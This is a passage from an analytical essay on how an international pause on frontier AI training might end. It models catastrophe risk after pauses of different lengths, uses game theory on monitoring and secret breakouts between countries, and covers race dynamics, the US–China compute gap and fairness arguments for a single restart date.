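| State hazard during development | 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 | 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 | 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 |
| Step hazard during development | 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 | 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 | 6 × 0.04 = 0.24 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.204 | 0.324 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 21% | 18% | 28% |

The pause lowers the risk in one case and raises it in the other, although the laboratory does exactly the same things in both.

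The next table applies the same change to Gan's scenario, again assuming a pause at the start of the takeoff period and no learning from it. Without a pause, the probability is 75%.

| If a laboratory advances twice as fast, its monthly step hazard rises | Probability after a 12-month pause | Probability after a 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (proportional) | 70% | 65% |
| 2.8 times (power of 1.5) | 74% | 75% |
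| 4 times (power of 2) | 78% | 85% |

A 12-month pause breaks even when doubling the speed roughly triples the monthly step hazard. How the hazard rises with speed matters more for a longer pause, because a longer pause leads to a faster restart. A two-year pause is better than a one-year pause if the step hazard is proportional to speed, but much worse if it rises with the square of speed.

Nobody has measured how step hazard changes with the speed of development. Belrose's argument about trial and error is a reason to expect it to rise faster than speed. Some safety work, such as watching how a new model behaves in long tasks, takes a fixed number of weeks, and a laboratory in a hurry may start the next generation before that work is finished. But if AI speeds up testing as much as development, each generation could still get the same number of tests, and step hazard might stay close to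 proportional to speed.

### How much safety research would have to achieve

These figures all assume that nobody learns anything during the pause, and even modest progress changes them a good deal. In the worst 12-month case, where step hazard rises with the square of speed, a year of safety research has to reduce all later hazard by about 8% for the pause to break even. For the 24-month pause, the reduction has to be about 29%, or 1.4% a month.

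Gan's central assumption, that each month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard, is far more optimistic. But Gan chose this figure to match AI Futures Project's guess that strict risk limits could lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and did not base it on measurements of what safety research has achieved.

The next table shows how the benefit of a 12-month pause depends on how productive safety research is. In every row except the first, the laboratory moves its capability research compute to safety during the pause and starts the pause at the best time. In all rows, it restarts at full speed, and step hazard is proportional to speed.

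| What safety research achieves | Probability of catastrophe after the pause |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| A quarter of Gan's central assumption | 54% |
| Half of it | 40% |
| All of it | 20% |
| All of it, but half the knowledge is lost by the end of the takeoff period | 33% |

On these figures, the productivity of safety research matters far more than the jump does. A pause lowers the probability by about 21 points if the research works even a quarter as well as Gan assumes, and by fewer than 5 if it achieves nothing.

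Someone deciding whether a pause is worth the jump in capability that follows it needs to know how much safety research can achieve without stronger models, and how much of that research still works on the models that come later. Belrose's view is that stronger models make for better research. Gan tests this by assuming that research productivity triples over the takeoff period and that half of earlier knowledge is lost. The best time for a 12-month pause then moves from the start of the period to about month nine, but waiting until then adds little. If laboratories restart at their original pace, the later pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for the immediate one.

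Laboratories could gather some evidence on both points before a pause begins. They could apply safety methods developed on models from two or three years ago, unchanged, to the newest models and measure how much of the benefit remains. If a method loses half its effect with each generation, a quarter of the effect remains after two, and laboratories might get through two generations in about a year after a long pause.

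## Judging whether a common date sets off a race

Chips, methods and testing limit how fast a restart can go, but rivalry also affects its speed. Before the common date, a country may start early because it expects others to do so. After the date, a laboratory may skip safety tests to finish ahead of competitors that started on the same day.

### Getting ready without breaking the rules

A training pause forbids large training runs but not preparation for them. A company that knows the end date could lawfully store data, write code, reserve chips, build data centres and secure electricity for them. It could also hire people who have managed large runs and let them practise on runs below the limit.

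A new power connection can take years, while reserving chips may take only weeks. Two years' notice gives companies time for nearly all of these preparations, and a well-prepared company could start its first training run within hours of the pause ending.

The race could also start a few months before the agreed date. The preparation that speeds up a lawful restart also speeds up a breakout, a secret restart before that date. An inspector who finds a cluster with its data loaded and its code tested in month 22 of a two-year pause has found nothing illegal. Rivals can see new buildings and power lines, but they can't tell whether the owner means to wait. Soviet weapons laboratories had stayed ready in the same way before the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

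A company that is ready to train also loses more money by waiting. It earns nothing from customers on the chips it has set aside for the first run, and it is paying engineers who have no large run to manage.

### Why a known last day weakens an agreement

Countries often keep an agreement because they want the other side to keep it too. If one cheats this month, the other can stop cooperating next month, and the cheater loses the benefits of future cooperation. Gan notes that repeated renewal could make a pause easier to sustain, because a longer "shadow of the future" supports cooperation.

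A fixed last day weakens the incentive to comply, because in the final month neither side has any future cooperation under the pause to lose. If both sides expect cheating in that month, they have nothing to protect in the month before it either, and in theory the agreement unravels back to its first day. I wouldn't expect governments to reason that far back, and they have other dealings that outlast a pause, such as trade and arms control. But the argument is serious for the last few months.

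The most obvious punishment, restarting one's own training after discovering a breakout, also deters less as the end date approaches. With two years left, the country that cheated would lose two years of shared restraint, but with one month left, the other side would only be restarting a month earlier than planned.

### Gan's agreement game

Gan asks when two countries would voluntarily keep a pause despite the temptation to break out. Gan's game covers the decisions at one review date during a 36-month pause. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret.

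Survival is worth 1 to each country and full control over advanced AI another 4. The two split control equally if they both pause or both race. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country then faces four possible outcomes:

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff before monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the rival does not respond | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
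| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Both advance | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Without monitoring, they race and each gets a payoff of 1.0.

Monitoring helps because a country that detects a breakout in time can restart, which leaves the cheat with 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is credible because restarting is worth 1.0 to the compliant country and waiting only 0.6. If *q* is the chance of timely detection, a breakout is worth q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so a chance of detection above about 32% is enough to make it the better choice.

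The time available for detection is the response window, *w*, which is the number of months a country has to detect and answer a breakout before it loses its position. If inspectors would detect a breakout at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they do so within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this to 32% gives the monitoring that deterrence requires:

m = 0.383 / w

With a 12-month window, *m* has to be about 0.032 a month, which means an average of 31 months before detection. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 × *m* for each country, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. The required *m* reaches that limit when the window is 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which is the critical window. If the real window is shorter, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs each country more than it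 gains from a joint pause.

This is a weak standard of security. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that broke out anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that wanted to hold that chance to 10% would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. This would cost about 5.2, more than three times what the government gains from cooperating.

### How the time to respond runs out

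The follower's response window depends on its catch-up time, the number of months it would need to match the capability of a leader that has stopped. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the six-month lead because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of methods and know-how from the leader, and diffusion fades as the gap closes.

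During a pause, the gap in capability between the two countries stays the same while both add chips. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more chips to work with and needs less time to catch up.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Monitoring needed, per month | Payoff from cooperating after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
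| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, cooperation is worth 0.70 and a race 1.0, so both countries would refuse to pay for the monitoring. A fixed inspection standard can fail even earlier. A promise to find any breakout within a year is good enough on the first day, but a breakout that starts at month 12 succeeds in 8.61 months, so inspectors who found it after ten months would meet the standard and still be too late.

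The date when cooperation ends, month 18.9, depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8, and if monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation never starts. Cooperation ends earlier, in month 10.9, if a country needs two months to restart after detecting a breakout, or if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. An agreement that also makes the follower match the leader's safety research holds until month 25.5, because a safer joint pause is worth more to both. Gan has no evidence for the values placed on survival and control, so the direction of these changes is more useful than the dates.

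### Rivals that are nearly equal

The follower catches up sooner when the two sides are nearly equal. If it has as much compute as the leader and is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause. Deterring the follower then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either side will accept.

If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead, so catch-up time is zero. Gan therefore asks how many months of normal progress a breakout must gain to be decisive. If six months is enough, no agreement can start at the assumed monitoring cost. If it takes 12 months, cooperation holds until month 12.4, and if it takes the whole 18-month takeoff period, until month 22.8. Anyone who believes that a lead of a few months is decisive should therefore doubt that near equals could keep a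 long pause.

### The last months before the date

Gan's game stops applying near the scheduled end of the pause. In the game, a breakout succeeds only if the follower catches up while the leader is still waiting. Once the follower needs more time to catch up than remains in the pause, the leader restarts on schedule first. In the 36-month example, this is true from month 31.8, when 4.2 months remain.

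The same figures suggest that shorter pauses are safer in this respect. Monitoring becomes too expensive at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. If the pause lasts less than about 26 months (18.9 + 6.89), the scheduled restart is by then too close for a breakout to succeed. A 36-month pause leaves about 13 months (from month 18.9 to month 31.8) in which a breakout has time to succeed and neither country will pay to deter it. The five-year pause in Plan A would leave more than three years like this, unless monitoring became cheaper or the two sides gained more from cooperating. If restarting takes two months, the longest pause without such a period falls from about 26 months to about 20.

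A fixed end date protects the agreement as well as weakening it, because a follower that can't overtake the leader before the leader restarts training has less reason to cheat. But cheating could still give the follower a head start, and Gan does not estimate what that would be worth.

A head start could matter a lot between laboratories that are nearly equal. Suppose two equal laboratories face a two-year pause and one secretly starts three months early, at month 21. By Gan's capability equation, it completes the takeoff period at month 28.5, and its rival, starting on time, finishes at month 30.5. The lead shrinks from three months to two because the later starter has more compute. But progress is fastest at the end, so when the early starter reaches 1 on the capability index, its rival is only at 0.38. Three months is also roughly how long a large pretraining run takes, so the early starter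 could have a new model almost finished on the day everyone else begins.

Inspections in the last few months therefore have to catch early starts within weeks, even those that gain time without overtaking anyone. That is a much harder standard than the game requires.

### What the game leaves out

Gan's game has two countries and no companies. Inspectors never raise false alarms, and a country that breaks out can't change its mind. The game covers one review date at a time, so it leaves out repeated renewals and renegotiation. It also includes only the money spent on monitoring, though inspections may reveal military or commercial secrets, which could do more harm. Even when cooperation is possible, racing remains an equilibrium, since neither side gains by pausing alone if it expects the other to race.

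The calculation also omits lawful preparation. A follower that had stored data and tested its code would catch up faster, so the window would close before month 18.9.

The game also assumes that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower overtakes it. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader still finishes the takeoff period first because its research is much faster. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to gain something, such as a military advantage.

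The game's 40% chance of catastrophe in a race is much lower than the 80% in Gan's simulations. If the game used the simulated risks, a country that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would become credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation would then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### The danger that remains after a joint pause

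Gan estimates from simulations that the probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race from the start. If both comply with a joint pause and safety research continues, a 12-month pause lowers it to 27%, a 24-month pause to 7% and a 36-month pause to 2.3%. A fourth year lowers it only to 1.5%.

These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one completes the takeoff period, perhaps because it uses its AI to stop the other's from doing harm. If the danger from each country instead lasts until its own takeoff period ends, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% probability of catastrophe, compared with 99% for a race. Most of the benefit disappears because the follower does safety research at half the leader's rate and still has to go through the dangerous stage.

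The difference between 7% and 79% comes from an assumption about what the winner does with its AI, and measuring chips or methods can't settle it. The 7% also depends on Gan's optimistic estimate of what safety research achieves, and on a takeoff that would last 18 months without a pause. If the takeoff would last 36 months instead, the 7% becomes 26%.

### A model of the race after the date

Once the date has passed, the concern shifts from cheating on the pause to how far teams will compromise on safety when each wants to build the first powerful AI, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) study in *Racing to the Precipice*.

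Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The larger μ is, the more winning depends on capability rather than on cutting corners. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at full enmity (*e* = 1) losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

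The probability of disaster depends on the number of teams, their enmity and what they know about each other. The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
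| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column. The one exception, which is outside the table, is that extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

Using a model in their recent paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find that dividing the same total resources among more firms moves spending from safety to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives.

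When everyone knows how far ahead the leading team is, a smaller lead makes disaster more likely. Suppose the lead is Δ and the leader chooses safety level *s*. To win, the second team has to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which makes winning worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. The second team is therefore content to lose as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 90%.

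A pause could change all of these factors. If weaker laboratories catch up while it lasts, the race would have more teams and the leader's margin would be smaller. Everyone learns from inspections how many chips the others have. Years of working together might reduce enmity, though a suspected breakout could undo that.

### Whether a close race is a dangerous one

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level only once. Real laboratories can watch their rivals and change course, and models that allow this give different results for teams that start out equal.

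*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds it. In the paper's pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind always races, because catching up raises its profits without adding to the danger, which depends only on the leader. Firms that are level can hold back together because each knows that the other will respond if it moves ahead.

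Whether they do so depends on the risk. When the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits, racing is the only equilibrium of this kind. At intermediate risk both racing and restraint are possible, and at high risk only restraint is. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder if firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. But firms in their model have a fixed top speed, so there is no overhang. After a real pause, a firm could gain far more while hiding its progress for the same length of time than it could have before the pause.

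*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic about countries starting with similar capabilities. In its model, which has not been peer reviewed, two countries each choose once between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the countries are close in capability, both race unless they consider a catastrophe much worse than losing. If they do, each will pause if it believes the other will, which the paper calls the "Trust" case. With a wider gap, the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it.

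The leaders of two AI companies have described something like the trust case. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and study a game in which each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, even though each would prefer that both stop. A firm that stops in this game can't restart, so the game is only a loose analogy for holding back after a pause.

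Whether a common restart date is dangerous therefore depends largely on what laboratories can see of each other's work on the first day and how soon they can respond. If each must decide how much to test without knowing what the others are doing, the older race model fits better. Mutual restraint is more plausible if inspectors stay in place and report on every large training run.

### Whether a pause freezes the gap between countries

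A pause that holds every laboratory at its own level keeps the gap in model strength unchanged. If the agreement lets followers train up to the leader's level, the gap closes, which takes about a year in Gan's example. Methods may spread under either rule, because papers circulate and people change jobs.

The main gap is between the United States and China. An article by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts it at six or seven months. Epoch AI's average is about seven months, based on model release dates. The ChinaTalk article estimates that the American lead is about two months longer than that, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before release.

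Chinese laboratories stay closer to American ones by training on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopting methods that American laboratories have already proved, and buying the same training environments later at a lower price. They also get some know-how through theft or conversation. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

Much of this rests on an estimate by IFP, an American think tank. IFP calculates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that the Chinese laboratories make up about half of that lead through distillation. The evidence on distillation is scarce, and the practice is changing. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says that, on early evidence, distillers can collect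 90–99% less data as a result. But users still see each step a model takes when it edits files and runs tests, so distillation still works for programming, the skill that matters most for automated AI research.

During a global pause, Chinese laboratories would have no newer American models to learn from, but they would have years to study the existing ones. Even if they matched the best of those models, they would still have less compute. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, so a laboratory with 16 times its rival's compute would advance four times as fast from the same starting point. After a two-year pause, it would finish the takeoff period in 6.5 months, while its rival would take 18 months without help from diffusion.

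During a pause, the gap in model strength may close while the gap in ability to build the next model stays wide. That ability is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues mean by capability. After a level start, the race between the United States and China would look close at first but probably wouldn't stay close unless China had built or obtained far more chips during the pause. The leading American companies are nearer to each other in both model strength and the ability to build the next model.

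A follower can be dangerous even when it is far behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower avoids a risky technology until it has caught up. A pause that let followers reach the frontier would end that restraint sooner. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries in exchange for the follower giving up one dangerous line of work. When being first is very valuable, this bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

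### The case that a common start calms rivals

A common date may also prevent a race. A country that can't see its rival's progress may wrongly conclude that it is behind and hurry to catch up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give this as a reason to make capabilities public. In a verified pause with one end date, each party knows how many chips the others have, which models they may use and when they may start training, so nobody has to guess whether a rival has already been training for six months.

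An experiment gives this argument some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which gave a larger immediate reward but raised the player's chance of a setback at the end. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe move more often. The unsafe move was also more common after an opponent had chosen it, with nearly twice the odds in the main statistical model.

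These results come from an exploratory analysis. The researchers' planned tests found that neither a higher risk of a setback nor a player's attitude to risk had a significant effect on behaviour. The effect of falling behind was also statistically fragile. If the pattern is real, a common start removes one cause of unsafe choices on the first day but not the other, since the first laboratory to skip a round of tests gives the rest a reason to do the same.

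What parties learn about each other may also alarm them. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart but cut back sharply on safety when they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find public information less risky than private information in most cases. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues found the least danger when nobody knew anything, but a verified pause can't keep parties that ignorant, because inspectors have to count the chips.

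Inspectors can also offer the least reassurance about training methods, which they can't count. A government may know exactly how many chips its rival holds and still fear that the rival has found a training method three times as efficient. Even a perfectly verified pause could therefore leave a government afraid of being behind, though less afraid than if its rival might also have been training in secret.

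The two effects of information probably apply to different rivals. If the United States still has many times China's compute when the pause ends, inspections would confirm the gap, and both countries would have less reason to take risks on the first day. But American companies would learn how close they are to each other. A race that starts on the common date therefore seems more likely between companies in the same country than between the two governments that negotiated the pause.

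## Deciding whether one date for all is fair

Governments might accept a common date, even one that could start a race, because they see any other ending as unfair. But people mean three different things when they call an ending fair:

- **Equal rules:** every party may resume frontier training on the same day and under the same limits.
- **Equal prospects:** every party has a similar chance of building the next generation of models, or of gaining from it.
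- **Equal protection from harm:** the safety of every country counts equally, including countries that train no frontier models.

A common date gives equal rules by definition, but it can still fail on prospects or protection.

### Equal rules and the case for one date

The strongest case for a common date is that it treats states as equals. The United Nations Charter rests on the "sovereign equality" of its members, and governments resent agreements that give them a lower status. The Washington naval treaty allowed the United States and Britain five tons of battleships each for every three of Japan's. In 1934 Japan asked for the same upper limit for all, and it gave notice to end the treaty when the other two refused. American negotiators also appealed to equality, replying that the ratio made the navies equally secure because the United States and Britain had more than one ocean to defend.

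Separate dates would also handicap the party that starts later. In the earlier example of two equal laboratories, the one that started three months early finished the takeoff period two months ahead. The party with the later date would have to watch its rival build that lead legally. Even an equal pause is hard for a country that is behind to accept. Muhammad Amir asks whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs.

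With a fixed date, no official has to decide who is ready to restart. The LessWrong post *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* criticises Plan A for leaving such decisions open. The plan would let the United States and China each disable the other's compute, but it has no detailed procedure for settling disputes without going that far. Whether a training practice is allowed depends on the view of a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout". The critic expects this to put governments off signing, and China to object to any body that could outvote it. One of the plan's creators replies that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation. A date in the treaty text would at least settle, without a vote, when training may resume.

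MIRI's draft agreement sets no date for ending the pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt until development can proceed safely, which they say could take decades. Somebody would have to judge when it was safe to resume. The draft puts an Executive Council in charge of the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members.

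A single date is also easier to check. Before that date, any training run above the limit is a violation, whoever owns the chips. If countries had different dates, an inspector who found a large run in a country that was free to train would have to find out who had ordered it. Epoch AI notes that current American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China. A company from a country with a late date could rent chips abroad in the same way and start early.

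Finally, a country that expects to restart last may refuse to join, and a pause that leaves out some countries is much less effective. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Someone who doesn't think equal rules are the test of fairness can still accept much of the case for a single date. A rule that inspectors can check, that needs no vote and that governments will sign is useful whatever fairness means. The claim that one date handicaps nobody is weaker, because it assumes that the parties restart from similar positions.

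### Equal prospects when one country holds most of the chips

The parties would restart from unequal positions. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. Older figures from May 2025, reported by Epoch AI, put the United States' share of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters at about three quarters and China's at 15%.

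China's share is hard to estimate because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which doesn't count smuggled chips, says smuggling is unlikely to close much of the gap with the big American cloud companies.

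A country may also host a large data centre but have little say over what is trained there, because five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The table shows what a common date would mean with these shares in two hypothetical cases. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, which would give the United States about 12.3 million and China about 1.7 million. In the first case, both stocks grow 2.5-fold a year during a two-year pause, the rate at which Epoch AI finds worldwide chip sales are growing. In the second, China keeps buying the same computing capacity every month, so its stock grows only 2.8-fold over the two years.

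| | United States (millions) | China (millions) | Ratio | Gap (millions) | China finishes the takeoff period later by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause, stocks at the start | 12.3 | 1.7 | 7 to 1 | 10.6 | 13 months |
| After the pause, both grow equally | 77 | 10.7 | 7 to 1 | 66 | 9 months |
| After the pause, Chinese purchases stay flat | 77 | 4.8 | 16 to 1 | 72 | 14 months |

The last column applies Gan's equation to each country as if it had a single laboratory. It assumes that both countries start the takeoff period with equally capable AI, learn nothing from each other and double their compute every six months after restarting. None of this is realistic, so the direction of the changes matters more than the number of months.

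Equal percentage growth widens the absolute gap in chips, but China finishes only 9 months behind instead of 13 because the extra chips shorten the takeoff period for both countries. The wider gap doesn't reduce China's chance of reaching a given level of capability soon after the United States. The gap would matter more once the new models existed, since the United States could run many more copies of them for research, business or military work.

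China's prospects do get worse if its purchases fall behind, and that may be the more realistic case. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 without access to foreign memory chips. This is partly because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping such controls, and estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Whether those sales go ahead could affect China's prospects more than moving the end date by a few months.

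Different start dates could in theory make up for countries having unequal numbers of chips. If the Chinese and American stocks kept growing at the same rate, China would have to start about a year before the United States for the two to finish together. The United States would have to keep its larger fleet out of frontier training for that year while its main rival advanced. A country with 1% of the world's chips would need a much longer head start. One date does give countries unequal chances, but this is a poor argument for separate dates because the countries with the most chips would have little reason to sign.

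It is a better argument for sharing what the chips produce. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and Manning define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They find three common motives: inclusive growth, technological self-determination for poorer countries, and geopolitical aims such as stronger partnerships. Access to a finished model might serve inclusive growth well, but it does less for self-determination if the supplier can cut it off.

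Suppliers sometimes withdraw access. In June 2026 the American government moved to block people outside the United States from Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds, and Anthropic suspended access worldwide, according to a Reuters report cited in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026). A promise of access would therefore be worth more to other countries if the agreement specified when a supplier may withdraw it.

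### Equal protection for countries with nothing to restart

Most countries have no frontier laboratory, so the common date gives them no new opportunity to train frontier models. They would still suffer from a catastrophe that began in another country's laboratory. Their position is unlikely to change much during a pause of a few years. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 Europe will own around 5% of global AI compute, and that all countries outside Europe, China and the United States will together own around 11%.

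Countries without laboratories could benefit later as customers, but they would weigh a fast restart differently from countries with them. Suppose a slower restart lowered the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points and delayed new models by a year. Both kinds of country would get the same protection, but one with laboratories would give up a year of profits and perhaps some military advantage, while one without them would lose only a year's use of better models. Equal rules obscure this difference, because a country with nothing to train can comply with any date without changing what it does.

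A common date can also make the restart more dangerous, because no laboratory can learn from another's attempt before starting its own. After a two-year pause, several laboratories might use the same untested method in their first large runs. If the method made models harder to control, they could all discover this in the same month. If one laboratory went first, the others could find the problem in its results and change their plans.

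The other laboratories would learn much from the first only if they waited for it to train and test a new generation of models, which would probably take around half a year. They would fall behind during those months, and that is the same handicap that makes governments refuse separate dates. The first laboratory would also have to report its failures honestly. Waiting would not protect anyone from a catastrophic first failure, because the harm would spread to countries that had held back.

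A single restart date could also give inspectors more work than they can do at once. Suppose twelve laboratories restart on the same day, each first run needs three weeks of checks, and there are four teams of inspectors. The last checks would finish after nine weeks, on day 63 of a 100-day run. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model for two months before inspectors finished checking it. More teams would solve this, and governments would have the whole pause to train them.

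Giving each country its own date would do little for learning or inspection. Most of the leading laboratories are American, so they would still restart together on the American date. An agreement would have to order the first runs by laboratory to spread them out. A lottery could set the order without an official choosing and give every laboratory the same chance. But the laboratories drawn last would have the same reason to cheat as a country with a late date. A common limit that rises in steps avoids that problem.

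The case against one date is strongest when fairness means protection from harm. Even then, it mainly counts against letting everyone train at full scale on the first day. A common date with a low initial limit on training scale could protect countries without laboratories better than separate dates with no limit.

### What governments have said about equal access

China has made the most official statements on equal rights to develop AI, and they cover all three senses of fairness. Two from July 2026 are mainly claims to equal rules. One is a position paper on global cyber governance from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Tao and Sun report that in it the ministry asserts every country's right to choose its own path of AI development, and opposes technological monopolies and exclusive arrangements. *China calls for inclusive AI development, rejects pressure to choose sides* (Zhang, 2026)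 reports the other, in which China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said that no country should have to take sides, and that digital sovereignty includes "the right to independently choose AI products".

Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that in September China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, a position closer to equal prospects. President Xi Jinping was closer to equal protection in July, when he opposed putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

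None of these remarks is about how a training pause should end. A government could cite a right to choose its own path either in support of a common date or against joining any pause, so a negotiator would have to ask China which it meant.

The American government has addressed the pause more directly, but not the question of equal rights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, as the Center for American Progress quotes him, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That leaves open what terms, if any, he would consider fair if China did pause. American export controls treat countries unequally, but the government defends them on national security grounds, and they aren't a position on a common restart.

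Many developing countries have backed the principle of wider access. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia were among the 29 states that founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its founding agreement aims for AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Zambia and China hosted a UN meeting on building AI skills and capacity, where Chinese delegates called for people everywhere to share equally in AI's benefits, according to Global Times' *China calls for preventing AI from becoming 'a game'*.

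Xinhua's *China delivers joint statement on AI accessibility at UN* (2026) describes a statement on behalf of 65 countries that calls for "equal accessibility for diverse groups and all countries". The statement concerns AI that helps disabled and older people, among others, and does not address who may train frontier models. Much of this record also comes from Chinese state media. The record shows what these governments were willing to sign alongside China, which may differ from what they would ask for in negotiations about a pause.

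At the Shanghai conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". MIRI's draft starts with two seats on its council, though it allows for more. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent. They expect other states to join out of concern about the risks, and suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions as a last resort.

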